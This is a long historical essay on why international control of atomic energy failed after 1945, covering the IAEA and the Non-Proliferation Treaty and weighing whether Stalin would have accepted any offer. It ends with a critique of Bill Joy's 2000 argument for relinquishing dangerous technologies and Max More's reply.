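President Dwight D. Eisenhower made a much more limited proposal to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". He suggested that governments with fissionable material give some of it to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for electricity, medicine and agriculture. He did not ask them to hand over their mines, plants or remaining stocks.

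International control had also become technically harder since 1946. Prospectors had found much more uranium than planners had expected, which, as Summerscales notes, made control of the mines unworkable. Both superpowers had been producing bomb material for years, and neither could easily have proved that it had declared all of it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. The Soviet Union had at first dismissed Eisenhower's proposal as propaganda, but it later helped negotiate the agency's statute and joined at the start. The statute gave the agency the tasks of promoting atomic energy and guarding against its misuse, which Lilienthal's board had also wanted to combine. On paper, its inspectors had strong rights, including access "at all times to all places and data". But these rights applied only to projects the agency had assisted and to plants that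 governments had agreed to put under its safeguards (its system of accounts and inspections).

In practice, few governments used the agency as a supplier. The United States and other exporters preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, on their own conditions. Summerscales argues that Atoms for Peace helped produce weapons programmes in France, India and Pakistan. India is the clearest case, because it took the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. France is a weak example, because its atomic programme began before Eisenhower's speech.

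### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made IAEA inspection a general obligation for countries without nuclear weapons. These countries promise not to acquire such weapons and to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful atomic energy. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep their weapons for the time being because they had tested one before 1967. All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

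The table compares this system with the proposals of the 1940s.

| Subject | American plan, 1946 | Soviet proposals, June 1947 | IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages the dangerous plants | Nations own the plants | Nations and companies own the plants |
| Inspection | The authority's own staff run the dangerous plants and search for secret ones | Periodic visits, with special investigations on suspicion | Regular checks on declared material, with wider access in countries that accept it |
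| States with weapons | None, once control is working | None, with a ban first | Five, with a promise to negotiate disarmament |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | Recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto applies | Reports to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

In its rules on ownership, inspection and punishment, today's system is closer to the Soviet proposals of 1947 than to the American plan. It differs from the Soviet proposals mainly in who may have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a ban that would have disarmed the United States, whereas the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let both superpowers keep their weapons and asked other countries not to acquire any.

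Iraq exposed the weakness that Lilienthal's board had expected in a system based on inspection. It had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. But after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much greater powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country discloses more about its nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to more places.

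The treaty also has no equivalent of the board's "red light". A country can build its own enrichment plant if it declares the plant and admits inspectors, so other governments have to judge its intentions. It can then leave the treaty on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. The board had hoped for a year or more of warning after a seizure. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

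The IAEA can suspend its assistance to a country that breaks its safeguards agreement, but for anything stronger it must turn to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea with no permanent member objecting, but in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions after a series of North Korean missile launches. This supports the narrower part of Baruch's case, that a permanent member might use the veto to shield a smaller country.

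### The return of international fuel supply

As enrichment technology spread, governments returned to the board's idea that an international body should supply reactor fuel. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, proposed restricting enrichment and the extraction of plutonium to plants under multinational control. Many countries refused to give up the right to build their own.

They did accept fuel reserves. Russia set one up at Angarsk in Siberia in 2010, and the IAEA opened another in Kazakhstan in 2017, which received its uranium in 2019. The IAEA owns the stock in Kazakhstan, about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is much like the denatured uranium that the board had wanted the Authority to lease.

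The Kazakh reserve is a last resort for countries that cannot buy fuel on the market because of a political dispute or some other exceptional disruption. A buyer must have a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA and be in good standing under it. The reserve removes one reason for building a national enrichment plant, but it does not prohibit such plants, even for countries that buy from it.

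## Whether agreement was ever possible

In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in the world, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Many writers see the failure of international control as a missed chance. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that if Truman had followed the approach Stimson and Acheson favoured in 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" that checked the spread of nuclear weapons.

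The claim has four parts:

1. American leaders could have made some better offer than Baruch's, and won consent for it at home.
2. Stalin would have accepted that offer.
3. Both governments would have kept to the agreement.
4. The agreement would have prevented the arms race.

The claim fails if any part is false, so it cannot be more likely than its least likely part. If, for illustration, each of the four parts had an even chance of being true given that the earlier ones held, the whole claim would have one chance in sixteen. A person can therefore find every part fairly plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

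### What Stalin wanted

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. This does not prove that he would have refused any agreement, though writers often treat it as proof. A leader who hoped for a deal would also have started building, since he could not count on getting one and a programme of his own would give him something to trade. The United States, too, kept making bombs while it negotiated.

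Stalin's attitude to inspectors is better evidence, because he would have had to accept some to get a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and that by "scientific exchange" he meant extracting knowledge from the Americans. He also does not appear to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Bohr had hoped that a shared danger would bring the two sides together, but Stalin seems not to have felt that danger strongly enough to give up much for protection from it.

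Stalin agreed in December 1945 to create the UNAEC, which surprised Byrnes. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko use Soviet and American archives to explain his decision in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). According to Bischof's review of the book, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), they found that Stalin had listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate Soviet diplomat, and decided to offer a "semblance of cooperation". He could do so safely because the talks would take place at the United Nations, where he could use the veto to stop them.

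Soviet advisers also doubted that an international authority would really be international. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, wrote in 1946 that such a body would be "in reality, probably… American". This fear was reasonable, because the United States could count on a majority at the United Nations and hardly anyone outside the American project had experience of running the plants that the Authority would own. Soviet delegates later objected publicly to an "international trust dominated by the United States", according to a New Zealand government record held by the National Library of New Zealand.

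Skobeltsyn's objection applies to the Acheson–Lilienthal report as much as to the Baruch Plan, since both would have given mines and plants to the Authority. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the report before they rejected Baruch's version. They may have been, but interest in a published study doesn't show that they would have let foreigners own Soviet uranium.

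The most promising Soviet documents date from the autumn of 1946. On 12 October Skobeltsyn wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation's "passive defense" was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Ten days later, Stalin approved Molotov's request to add a call for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet disarmament proposals.

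Stalin was approving inspection in secret messages, where he had no foreign audience to impress. But he and Molotov were discussing what to say in public, and the wording kept the Soviet veto. The text that Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* sent for approval on 26 November placed control "in the system of the Security Council". (Druzhkov was a code name for Stalin.) Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2151, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* replied by asking for two control commissions, a temporary one for arms reduction and a permanent one for atomic energy. He did not want Molotov to draw attention to the first being temporary.

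Holloway concludes that the two men paid careful attention to the Soviet position but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so he had reason to criticise the Baruch Plan and propose a coherent alternative. This reading fits the order of events, since the Soviet position changed only after Skobeltsyn warned that the old one looked bad.

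Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had conducted the negotiations, so his opinion carries considerable weight. But he was speaking from memory, and the second half of his remark conveniently places some of the blame on Truman. It also gives slight support to the view that a chance for agreement was missed, because it links Stalin's refusal to what he expected of Truman.

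Vaynman argues that Stalin refused partly because he was close to having a bomb. That fits 1949 better than 1946, when Soviet engineers were struggling with large-scale uranium separation and started their first experimental reactor only in late December. Stalin rejected the American plan with years of expensive and uncertain work still ahead, which suggests that he was more committed to building a bomb than Vaynman's explanation requires.

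### What Truman could have offered

Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. In July 1946 he wrote to Baruch that the United States should stand by its programme and not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Baruch had drafted much of the policy himself, but after this letter he had no authority to offer early disarmament even if he had wanted to.

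The main military reason for keeping the bomb was to offset the Soviet army. American intelligence estimated in November 1945 that this army would have a great advantage in numbers in any land war in Europe or on the Asian mainland, even if Britain and France fought on the American side. Groves went further and held that the United States could give up the bomb only once there was an enforceable ban on war itself, which he did not expect.

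American leaders also thought they had time to wait. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves's twenty-year forecast. Officials in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that the Soviet economy's annual output was roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. This should have worried American leaders, because it meant the Soviet government could pay for a bomb if it wanted one badly enough.

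Groves had another reason for confidence, which he kept secret. The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust. He claimed in December 1945 that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of world uranium output and 65 per cent of the thorium supply. Its most valuable source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 per cent uranium. According to Summerscales, the United States kept control of the mine after the war to deny the ore to the Soviet Union.

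A share of current uranium output is a poor guide to how much ore a determined government can mine. The Soviet Union had access to the uranium mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, and could work poorer ores that no company would have mined. Groves thought that using such ores quickly would take a revolution in extraction methods. Few people could correct him, because few knew what his forecast depended on.

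The value of any agreement depended partly on how long the American atomic monopoly would last. If it lasted twenty years, the United States would lose little by holding out for ideal terms, but if it lasted only four, as Bush and Conant had predicted, an imperfect agreement was worth much more. Baruch and his associates expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades, so they preferred no deal to a weaker one.

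Whether Washington wanted a deal depends on which officials' motives are in question. Craig and Radchenko argue that the Baruch Plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that Lilienthal's board sincerely believed in its scheme, but think that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. At about that time, the American ambassador in Moscow called Gromyko's plan "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946). He urged Washington to recapture the "moral ascendancy" by offering to discuss all weapons, not only the atomic bomb. But he also identified inspection as the basic issue, which suggests that he had a real objection as well as a concern for public opinion.

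Truman could have improved on Baruch's terms by dropping the clause on the veto, announcing a pause in assembling bombs, or sending someone to talk privately with Stalin. But he could not have given up the bombs before inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union, and Stalin was unwilling to let inspectors look freely for secret plants. No change of wording or negotiator would have resolved this conflict, so a full agreement on abolishing the bomb was very unlikely in 1946. A smaller agreement is harder to rule out because it might have needed fewer inspectors.

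### Spies, Iran and Eastern Europe

A spy scandal in early 1946 further limited Truman's options. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with evidence of a Soviet spy ring that was collecting atomic secrets, and the story became public in February 1946. Craig and Radchenko argue that the scandal made it politically impossible for Truman to push seriously for sharing atomic knowledge. They suspect that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover leaked the story to stop international control. Bischof finds this plausible, but it is unproven.

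Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), another review of their book, finds this argument persuasive and quotes the phrase "political suicide" for any scheme that involved trusting Moscow while giving up the monopoly. There is reason for some caution, because the scandal did not stop the United States from making an offer. The State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March, after the scandal broke, and in June Baruch presented a plan that would eventually have ended the monopoly. The scandal more likely made the offer stricter and later concessions harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about how much Soviet espionage changed American policy.

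Congress became less willing to share. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty could have overridden this ban, but the kind of informal exchange Bush had initially wanted would now have needed a vote in Congress.

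The disputes over territory came in the same months. The Soviet Union had kept troops in northern Iran since 1941 under a wartime arrangement. It missed the 2 March 1946 deadline for withdrawing them and pulled them out that May, after strong protests. It was also imposing friendly governments in Poland and Romania and pressing Turkey for concessions. In February George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent the State Department his "Long Telegram", which described Soviet policy as inherently expansionist and argued against cooperation. By mid-1946 Truman had decided that concessions were the wrong response to Soviet behaviour.

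Soviet leaders also had grievances. The historian Vladislav Zubok suggests that Truman's cancellation of lend-lease, the American programme of wartime aid, hardened Soviet attitudes in 1945. Soviet leaders could also see that the United States was using, or trying to use, the bomb to apply diplomatic pressure. Craig and Radchenko find that Molotov responded at the London conference by pushing harder for Soviet aims in Eastern Europe and North Africa.

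In principle these disputes could have been part of a bargain. In June 1945 Stimson thought the United States might ask for a settlement over Eastern Europe in return for sharing atomic information, but by September he had given up hope of such concessions. Washington could instead have openly accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe in exchange for inspections, which would have been hard to defend to Congress and to voters of Polish descent. Stalin also already had troops there, so an American promise to accept his control would not have been worth much to him.

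### What the historians disagree about

Some historians stress the American terms. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) traced how American officials kept the advantages of the atomic monopoly while asking the Soviet Union to take the early risks. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* described those officials' belief that the bomb was a source of power and that secrecy and uranium purchases would prolong the monopoly. Larry Gerber (1982) treated the plan as part of a wider US effort to build a postwar order that suited American interests.

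Other writers think Stalin would have refused any terms. Times Higher Education says there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow" and that Soviet leaders would not have accepted giving weapons to an international authority, whatever tactics Washington used. Vaynman agrees that Stalin would not have accepted any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. Craig and Radchenko blame both governments, because neither was prepared to give up sovereignty to something like a world government.

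The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Bernstein and Herken explain why the United States offered what it did, while the others ask whether a different offer would have succeeded. One can consistently believe that Baruch's terms were unfair and that Stalin would also have refused fair ones. Even Bernstein concluded that neither power was ready to take the risks the other required, which does not imply that Truman threw away an agreement.

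The evidence on American policy is good enough to reject the idea that the Soviets simply refused a generous offer. But to show that a chance for agreement was missed, historians would also need evidence that Stalin would have accepted a different offer, and those critical of the United States have found no strong evidence that he would have. Oppenheimer, who had more reason than most to regret the outcome, took a similar position in 1948, writing that blaming Soviet non-cooperation gave "a most essential part of a true answer", but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed. Among other things, he criticized the United States for relying on the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

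According to Times Higher Education, Craig and Radchenko's most general argument is that neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. This is too strong as a rule about atomic weapons, since both governments later signed agreements that carried a larger risk. It is more convincing for the complete ban proposed in 1946, under which a few hidden bombs would have mattered far more.

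### Several causes, each of them sufficient

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They point to the difficulty of ordering the stages, the conflict between inspection and Soviet security, weak support for control in Washington, Stalin's opposition, the quarrels between the two powers, and confused policymaking. Clearer and better-informed American decisions would therefore probably not have been enough. They suggest that only much larger changes might have produced an agreement:

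- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in world affairs, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, because the Soviets expand less or the Americans object less.
- The two powers are equal in both conventional and atomic strength, so that they can make a symmetrical bargain.
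- Policymakers look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more.
- The United States destroys the Soviet atomic programme in a preventive strike, or forces Moscow to stop it.

Later events give the third some support, since the first treaty limiting the superpowers' nuclear forces came in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. They are weaker evidence about the first. Stalin died in 1953 and his successors joined the IAEA, but they had inherited a working arsenal and had no reason to repeat the choice of 1945.

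Some Americans proposed forcing the Soviet Union to accept international control, though that would hardly count as agreement. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot called for an ultimatum demanding that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have atomic bombs dropped on its atomic plants. The threat would have been difficult to carry out. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners had too little information to choose targets with confidence. A strike would probably have started a general war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe.

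Calling the outcome "overdetermined" can make it sound more fixed than it was. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the causes were connected. Distrust made inspection look more dangerous, and refusing inspection increased distrust. Reducing distrust early enough might therefore have weakened several causes at once, whereas removing one of several independent causes would have left the others in place. This is why the years before 1946 deserve separate attention.

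### Earlier openings

Bohr's 1944 proposal had a large advantage over later proposals because nobody had an atomic bomb yet. The United States would have had plants to place under control but no weapons to destroy, so it and the Soviet Union would have been less unequal. The two countries were also still fighting a common enemy.

Stalin would have learned little from being told about the Manhattan Project. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for Moscow, had reported Britain's interest in an atomic bomb as early as 1941, and Stalin expanded his own atomic research in 1943. Bohr wanted to consult him mainly as a sign of trust. The secrecy signaled distrust instead, because Stalin knew that his allies were hiding the project from him. Soviet agents were already reporting on British research before the Manhattan Project began, however, so Bischof's claim that secrecy "invited" Soviet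 spying puts too much of the blame on it.

A friendly disclosure alone would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. In Craig and Radchenko's account, he thought the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had destroyed the world's balance of power. An earlier conversation would have made the bomb less of an insult, but the United States would still have had a weapon the Soviet Union lacked. Bohr's advice would have made a difference only if real negotiations had followed, and in 1944 neither Churchill nor Roosevelt wanted them.

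Roosevelt would not necessarily have offered to share control of the bomb had he lived, although his death in April 1945 is often treated as a turning point in such accounts. He had signed the secret Hyde Park agreement with Churchill, and Craig and Radchenko argue that he intended to practise a form of atomic diplomacy himself. He might still have handled Stalin more skilfully than Truman did.

Of the proposals that an American official actually put to a president, Stimson's of September 1945 seems the most likely to have led to agreement. He proposed a covenant in which the Soviets would refrain from atomic development, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses and agree not to use the bomb. A private approach would have spared both governments from defending fixed positions in public. It would also have tested Soviet intentions at little risk, since the United States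 could have withdrawn if the Soviets offered nothing in return.

But by then Stalin's crash programme was about a month old. Stimson was asking him to abandon it while the United States kept its plants and experts, and probably kept its existing bombs in storage. Stalin would most likely have accepted the talks, taken whatever information they brought, and gone on building. John Lewis Gaddis, a historian of the Cold War, makes the opposite criticism of Truman, that he lost bargaining power late in 1945 by committing the United States to international control before getting anything in return.

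A private channel still existed a year later. In November 1946 Smith told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Dekanozov, that Truman was interested in atomic control, and said he would like to see Stalin when Stalin returned from his holiday at Sochi. Stalin had recently approved Molotov's point about inspection bodies. A serious private discussion of what those bodies could inspect, and who could block them, probably would not have produced a treaty, but it might have shown whether the Soviet wording reflected any real willingness to accept inspection.

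### Whether an agreement would have lasted

The third part of the claim requires that, if Stalin had signed, he, his successors, and a series of American presidents and Congresses would have kept the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think it might soon have broken down, because every kind of monitoring was difficult and either country could have changed its mind.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet violation is a fair guide to what might have happened under the Gromyko Plan. It is less relevant to the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme, under which foreign staff would have mined Soviet uranium and any other mine would have been a breach.

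Much would then have depended on finding the other mine. American intelligence was not capable of this in the 1940s. One American war plan assumed that the atomic monopoly would most probably last until 1956, seven years longer than it did. The Authority's geologists would have known more if the Soviet government had let them travel freely.

American commitment was uncertain too. If the Senate had approved the treaty, later Congresses would still have had to tolerate an international body running Oak Ridge and Hanford while relations with Moscow got worse. Even Oppenheimer had lost faith by 1947. He went to see Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor at the UNAEC, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

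The fourth part of the claim is easier to accept than the others. A ban on national bombs would have prevented an atomic arms race for as long as it lasted. The two powers would still have competed in armies, bombers and missiles, and with atomic plants in several countries, they could have restarted the atomic race within months of the ban collapsing. But even a few years' delay would have had some value at a time when the United States had a handful of bombs and nobody had a hydrogen bomb.

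For that reason, a more modest version of the missed-chance claim is easier to defend. Some limited step, such as a pause in assembling bombs or private talks before the public speeches, might have slowed the race or made the two governments less afraid of each other. That is possible, and trying would have required little sacrifice. But people usually mean much more than this when they say that the world nearly abolished the bomb in 1946.

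### What the evidence can settle

Historians could say little about Stalin's reasons until fairly recently. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway recalled that when he began studying Soviet nuclear policy, he had only official statements, opaque military writing and information from the American government. The sources improved in the late 1980s. The cables from Stalin's personal files became available later, and most of them concern the last three months of 1946.

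They are therefore good evidence of how Stalin managed the UN debate, but they do not show how he would have answered Bohr's proposal in 1944 or Stimson's in September 1945, because nobody put either to him. A record of Stalin discussing, before Hiroshima, what he would want in return for forgoing a bomb would change the argument considerably. Without one, historians have to infer his answer from his habits, which give little reason to think he would have agreed.

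The atomic negotiations are also a single case, and one major chance event, such as Stalin's death, might have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend learning from the many decisions made along the way as well as from the outcome. Historians can show, for example, that Groves's secrecy misled Truman about how long the American monopoly would last, whether or not a better-informed Truman could have reached an agreement. They cannot work out from 1946 alone how much each obstacle mattered, because the veto, the order of stages, Soviet secrecy and the quarrel over Europe were all present at once.

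## How Bill Joy used the episode in 2000

In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used the failure of 1946 as a warning about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, none of which needs uranium. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the technology magazine Wired, that these technologies could lead to human extinction and that people should leave parts of them undeveloped. He gave the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan only two paragraphs, but he returned to the history of the atomic bomb throughout.

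### What Joy feared and what he proposed

Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and came to believe that engineers might build one by 2030.

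Joy also worried about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, had described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one yet.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots could all copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once.
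2. Making them would take knowledge but no rare materials or large plants, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction.
3. Defences would come too late or be just as dangerous. Drexler had proposed a shield of molecular machines to hunt down harmful ones, but Joy feared that the shield might attack living things.
4. The only realistic alternative is to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous.

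Joy called this last step relinquishment. He defined it as restricting the development of such technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than a ban on weapons because it would also stop some research meant for medicine or industry. He never listed the research he wanted to stop, so readers could not tell how much of genetics or computing he would have kept.

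### The two paragraphs on 1946

Joy approached the 1946 proposals through Oppenheimer's career. Shortly after Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists thought that work on the bomb should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, so that the United Nations, which was about to be founded, would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and thought the work really continued because of momentum. Oppenheimer's reason is less strange in light of Bohr's argument for consulting other governments early, since governments cannot negotiate controls on a weapon they have not heard of. But Joy was right that the project had outlived its original purpose of getting the bomb before Hitler did.

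Joy then described the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer had helped to write. He called its proposal "a form of relinquishment", in which states would give up nuclear weapons work to an international agency. His assessment relied on the historian Richard Rhodes, whose book *Visions of Technology* had recently appeared. Joy quoted Rhodes as crediting the report with finding a way to prevent a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government". Rhodes criticised Baruch for "burdening the plan with conventional sanctions", but conceded that Stalin's government would "almost certainly" have rejected the plan anyway.

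Joy repeated this concession and added that American politics and distrust on both sides had defeated other sensible efforts, which he did not name. He concluded, "The opportunity to avoid the arms race was lost, and very quickly."

That conclusion is stronger than Rhodes's verdict supports. If Stalin would almost certainly have refused the plan even without sanctions, Baruch's changes made very little difference, and there was hardly an opportunity to lose in 1946. Joy may have meant that a better chance existed earlier, or that the efforts he left unnamed were more promising, but he argued for neither. What historians have since learned about Stalin supports Rhodes's concession.

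Rhodes's praise is also generous, since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report relied on denaturing, which does not work for plutonium. Joy did not mention this, so a reader who knew the episode only from his essay would think that experts had solved the problem of control and politicians had failed to adopt their solution.

Joy also dated the arms race too late, placing its start after the Soviet test of 1949 and the hydrogen bombs that the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested by 1955. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, seven months before Lilienthal's board finished its report. The correct date would have helped Joy's argument, because he wanted people to act before a race starts.

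### Giving work up and handing it over

"Relinquishment" describes only part of what the board proposed. States would have given up their uranium mines, separation plants and plutonium reactors, but the Atomic Development Authority would have continued the same work, including research on atomic explosives. Joy, by contrast, wanted nobody to do certain research.

The board had rejected a ban on further research because the Authority would then not know what to look for, and the same reason counts against Joy's proposal. If governments had agreed in 2000 to stop all work on self-replicating molecular machines, inspectors would have had to recognise a secret project that might have looked like ordinary chemistry. They would have had little idea which signs to look for if nobody could study the subject.

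Joy could reply that the technologies he feared are dangerous even in the laboratory. An engineered virus can escape during research, a danger that theoretical work on bomb design does not pose. This difference is a good reason not to copy the report exactly. But he still needed expert inspectors, and he did not explain how they would maintain their expertise. He proposed a strict code of ethics for scientists and engineers, who would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

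Joy recognised the problem that international ownership was meant to solve. He wrote that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. In 1946 the board proposed putting all the dangerous work in one organisation, so that anyone else who did it would be in breach. In genetics, this might have meant confining the riskiest virus experiments to a few international laboratories. Joy did not suggest anything like this, although it is the most obvious idea to borrow from the report.

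Oppenheimer's career included a closer parallel to relinquishment. In October 1949, a committee of scientific advisers he chaired recommended against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The advisers wanted the United States to leave the weapon undeveloped rather than hand it to an international body. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to proceed.

Joy drew hope instead from what he called a "shining example" of relinquishment, the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in 1969. As Joy explained it, developing these weapons took enormous effort, but rogue states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer without them. The United States acted alone and set no conditions, which avoided the question of who should go first, over which Baruch and Gromyko had divided. It could do so partly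 because it kept its nuclear weapons.

Joy presented the 1972 convention on biological weapons as a continuation of this success and left out the large secret programme that the Soviet Union ran in violation of it. The violation shows that one country's restraint, even when followed by a treaty, may not stop a determined rival, but it does not refute Joy's point that the United States gained by not perfecting weapons that others could copy.

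Joy used the 1946 episode mainly as a warning about delay. Near the end of his essay, he regretted that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, had begun "roughly 15 years too late". Fifteen years earlier, in 1942, the Manhattan Project was just starting, so by that standard even the Acheson–Lilienthal report came about four years late.

This point has some merit, because when Bohr made his proposal in 1944, nobody yet had a bomb to give up. But Joy did not discuss a drawback of acting early. People have to agree on what to forbid before they know what is possible. A treaty on assemblers in 2000 would have had to define machines that nobody had built. Lilienthal's board had working reactors and separation plants to examine, and it still expected to redraw its line between dangerous and safe activities.

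### Why Joy thought 1945 was simpler

Joy wrote that the situation in 1945 had been simpler than the one in 2000, and he gave several reasons throughout the essay.

| Subject | Atomic technology in 1945, according to Joy | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Government laboratories, working in secret | Almost entirely companies, working for profit |
| Civilian and military uses | "Reasonably separable" | No clear division |
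| What a maker needs | Uranium or plutonium, and secret information | Ideas, which people can copy freely |
| Signs of a violation | Atomic tests and radioactivity | Work in ordinary laboratories and on computers |
| Last step before success | Large and difficult | Possibly sudden |
| Who could do great harm | States | Individuals and small groups too |

Joy was wrong to say that civilian and military uses were reasonably separable in 1945. The board's case for international ownership started from their overlap.

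Joy's point about monitoring is only partly right. The United States detected the Soviet test in 1949, but by then the Soviet Union already had a bomb. Detecting tests can show that control has failed, but it gives little warning beforehand.

The difference in materials matters most. The board could start by controlling mines, but ideas, as Joy put it, do not need to be "mined and refined". Without a scarce material to control, an agency would have to watch people, laboratories and computer files. Joy accepted this and called for a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

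He also expected companies to object to revealing trade secrets, and hoped that new protections for intellectual property would make openness acceptable. This problem resembles the 1946 trade-off between transparency and security, except that the inspected party fears competitors instead of enemy bombers. It may be easier to solve, because a court can compensate a company for a stolen design. But the 1946 episode provides little evidence either way, since there was hardly any atomic industry to resist control.

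Joy thought the political problem was somewhat easier than in 1945, because the Cold War was over and the United States was not facing an enemy that threatened its civilisation. The main pressures to keep developing dangerous technologies were now economic competition and curiosity. But he judged the technical problem to be harder. International control had failed when that problem was simpler, so his proposal depended heavily on the politics having improved.

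### The replies

The philosopher Max More answered Joy that May in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More had helped to found the institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He called relinquishment unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits, and unethical, because the delay would harm the sick and the poor. If only some countries held back, he argued, they would disarm themselves and leave the most powerful tools to people with worse intentions. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and build defences against their misuse.

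More did not discuss the plans of 1946. His one argument from nuclear history was that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. That argument is too simple, because controls can fail to stop some countries and still keep the number of nuclear-armed states far below what people once expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but when More wrote there were eight. South Africa had built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

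More's warning about disarming alone is closer to the debate of 1946, when Truman gave Baruch much the same reason for keeping the bomb. The warning is a good objection to giving up a defence that a rival can overcome, but it is weaker against Joy's biological example, where the United States judged that its own research would mostly help its enemies.

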